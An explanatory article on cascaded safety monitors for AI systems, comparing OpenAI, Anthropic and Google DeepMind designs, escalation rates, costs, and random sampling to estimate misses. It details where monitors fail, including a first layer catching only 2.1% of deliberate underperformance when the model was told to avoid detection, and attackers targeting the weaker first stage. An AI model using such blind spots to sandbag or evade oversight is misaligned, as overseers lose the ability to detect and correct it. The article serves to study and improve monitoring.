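OpenAI uses the topic of a conversation to decide what to escalate. It says small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content on topics such as biology and self-harm. An internal reasoning monitor called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed policy. Anthropic's first stages look for signs of harm rather than for particular topics.

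Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, since a topic filter doesn't have to distinguish a student's question from an attacker's. But a topic filter also escalates all the harmless content on the topic. If 3% of traffic concerned biology, a perfect topic filter would send all of that 3% to the reasoning monitor, while a first stage that detected harm might send less.

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait for it, but a harmful reply may reach them before the check finishes. The company can still intervene afterwards, which is more useful against someone who needs many answers than against someone who needs one.

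OpenAI gives no escalation rate or error rate for the whole cascade, but it has tested the second stage, Safety Reasoner, separately. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model applies several policies to each item and must get every label right. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2% of items, and the two open models based on the same approach on 46.3% and 43.6%. The scores look low partly because of the requirement to get every label right. For example, if each item had ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 94% of the time would pass about 54% of items.

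OpenAI puts smaller classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner because it is difficult to run a reasoning monitor on everything. In the same document, OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator with a stable policy and plenty of labels might therefore do better with a trained classifier as the second stage, and keep the reasoning monitor for policies that change often.

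In September 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks the model's reasoning and actions in real time for signs that it is acting against its instructions or safety rules, and intervenes when the problem is severe. The monitor has two layers, and OpenAI intends the first to have higher recall than the second. OpenAI describes the compute cost only as "significant".

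### Harm that the first stage passes

A cascade's recall can't exceed that of its first layer, which can be very low for some kinds of behaviour, as the Astra monitor shows. OpenAI instructed the model to do worse on tests than it could, then measured how often the first layer flagged this. Recall was close to zero on a multiple-choice test and below 50% on coding tasks, where it fell to 2.1% when OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection. If the second layer reads only what the first one flags, the cascade would catch at most 2.1% of those cases. The coding test had only 50 tasks, with three runs of each, and the model was following instructions, so the result doesn't show how often deliberate underperformance would go undetected in ordinary use.

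In auto mode, the first stage accounts for less than half of the misses, 6.6 of the 17 percentage points on real actions and 1.8 of the 5.7 on synthetic ones. An attacker could raise that share by targeting the first stage, which is usually the weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) warn that even a small loss of quality there could help attackers a great deal. Their results can't be used to measure how much, because their red-teamers had attacked other classifiers and knew nothing about the ones in the study.

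Anthropic's researchers have argued both ways about whether a probe is a safe first stage. The 2025 study suggests that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic argued in 2026 that probes are harder to fool, because changing a model's internal activations is harder than changing its output. The red-team results give some support to the second view. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the cascade that starts with a probe. They found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight questions.

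A paid programme can miss weaknesses that more determined people would find. No one in Anthropic's programme found a method that fully worked on all eight questions against the earlier cascade either, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues say that their own techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

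One defence is to escalate more. When the first stage uses almost no compute, total compute is proportional to the escalation rate, so doubling the rate in Anthropic's newest cascade would raise its relative compute from 3.5 to about 7, still only a quarter of what the first cascade used. The operator could also accept more false alarms and make each one less harmful. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that they would block more harmless requests. Anthropic says that when a biology request triggers a block, a less capable model answers it.

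### Random checks of passed items

An operator can estimate how many harmful items the first stage misses by checking a random sample of the items it passed. If two of 10,000 sampled items are harmful, the estimate is 200 per million passed items. Because that count is so small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 24 to 720 per million.

This uncertainty also affects recall. Suppose the first stage receives a million items, escalates 950 harmful ones and passes 900,000 items without escalating them. If 200 per million of the passed items are harmful, it missed about 180, for a recall of 84%. Across the interval, recall ranges from 59% to 98%. Estimating the miss rate to within 20% would take about 480,000 checks.

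If an operator checks *n* items and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful items is below about 3/*n*, which is 300 per million for 10,000 checks. For the cascade of monitors A and B, where the true rate is about 56 per million, an operator who checked 10,000 items would find none harmful 57% of the time.

Monitor B could check the sample for 200,000 units, which adds about 7% to the cost of the cascade on a million items. But B would also flag about 50 harmless items in the sample, so a person would have to read everything it flagged to find the real misses. B might also overlook the same items that A missed. The operator therefore needs people to read part of the sample in full, whether or not B flags it.

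Another way to find misses is to run a second, different classifier on live traffic and look for disagreements. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one that cost $0.223 per 1,000 requests, compared with $0.017 for the main classifier. Running both on everything would cost 14 times as much as running the main classifier alone, but running the second on a random 1% of requests would add 13%. The second classifier raised no false alarms on 150 harmless requests, though a test of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

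Random checks work better against persistent attackers than against single requests. If the operator checks 1% of passed items, a single harmful request has a 1% chance of being checked, but an attacker who gets 500 past the first stage has a 99% chance of having at least one checked. The operator has to sample across all scores, because requests from an attacker who has learned to fool the first stage will score far below the threshold.

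### Comparing the systems

The savings in this table are relative to running each cascade's second stage on every input. The savings for the two Claude cascades are calculated from the published cost ratios and escalation rates.

| Cascade | First stage | Second stage | Share escalated | Saving | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Probe or retrained layer | Full-size classifier | Varied | Over 10-fold | Little loss of accuracy |
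| First cascade for Claude | Small language model | Language model three times the size | 10% | 2.3-fold | 0.036% of traffic refused |
| Newest cascade for Claude | Probe | Probe and language model | 5.5% | 18-fold | 0.050% of traffic refused |
| Google DeepMind's study | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 2% | About 50-fold | Weighted error below Flash's 2.04% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | One-token verdict | Same model with reasoning | 8.5% of harmless actions | Not given | 0.4% false positives, 17% misses on 52 cases |
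| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | Topic classifiers | Reasoning monitor | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The savings are roughly comparable, although each depends on how much of the traffic looks suspicious and how expensive the second stage is. The other cost figures have different baselines. Anthropic's 3.5% is relative to what an older pair of monitors used, while the 16% that OpenAI reported for some launches is a share of the company's total compute.

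The error figures aren't comparable. The refusal rates for Claude include every blocked request, harmful or harmless, while auto mode's 0.4% covers only harmless actions. That 0.4% is also a rate per action, so a session with 50 monitored actions has about an 18% chance of at least one false block. One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts doesn't give a miss rate, because many attempts may be failed drafts of the same attack and one working method can let through any number of harmful requests. Google DeepMind's weighted error combines misses and false positives, so a cascade could lower it while catching less harm.
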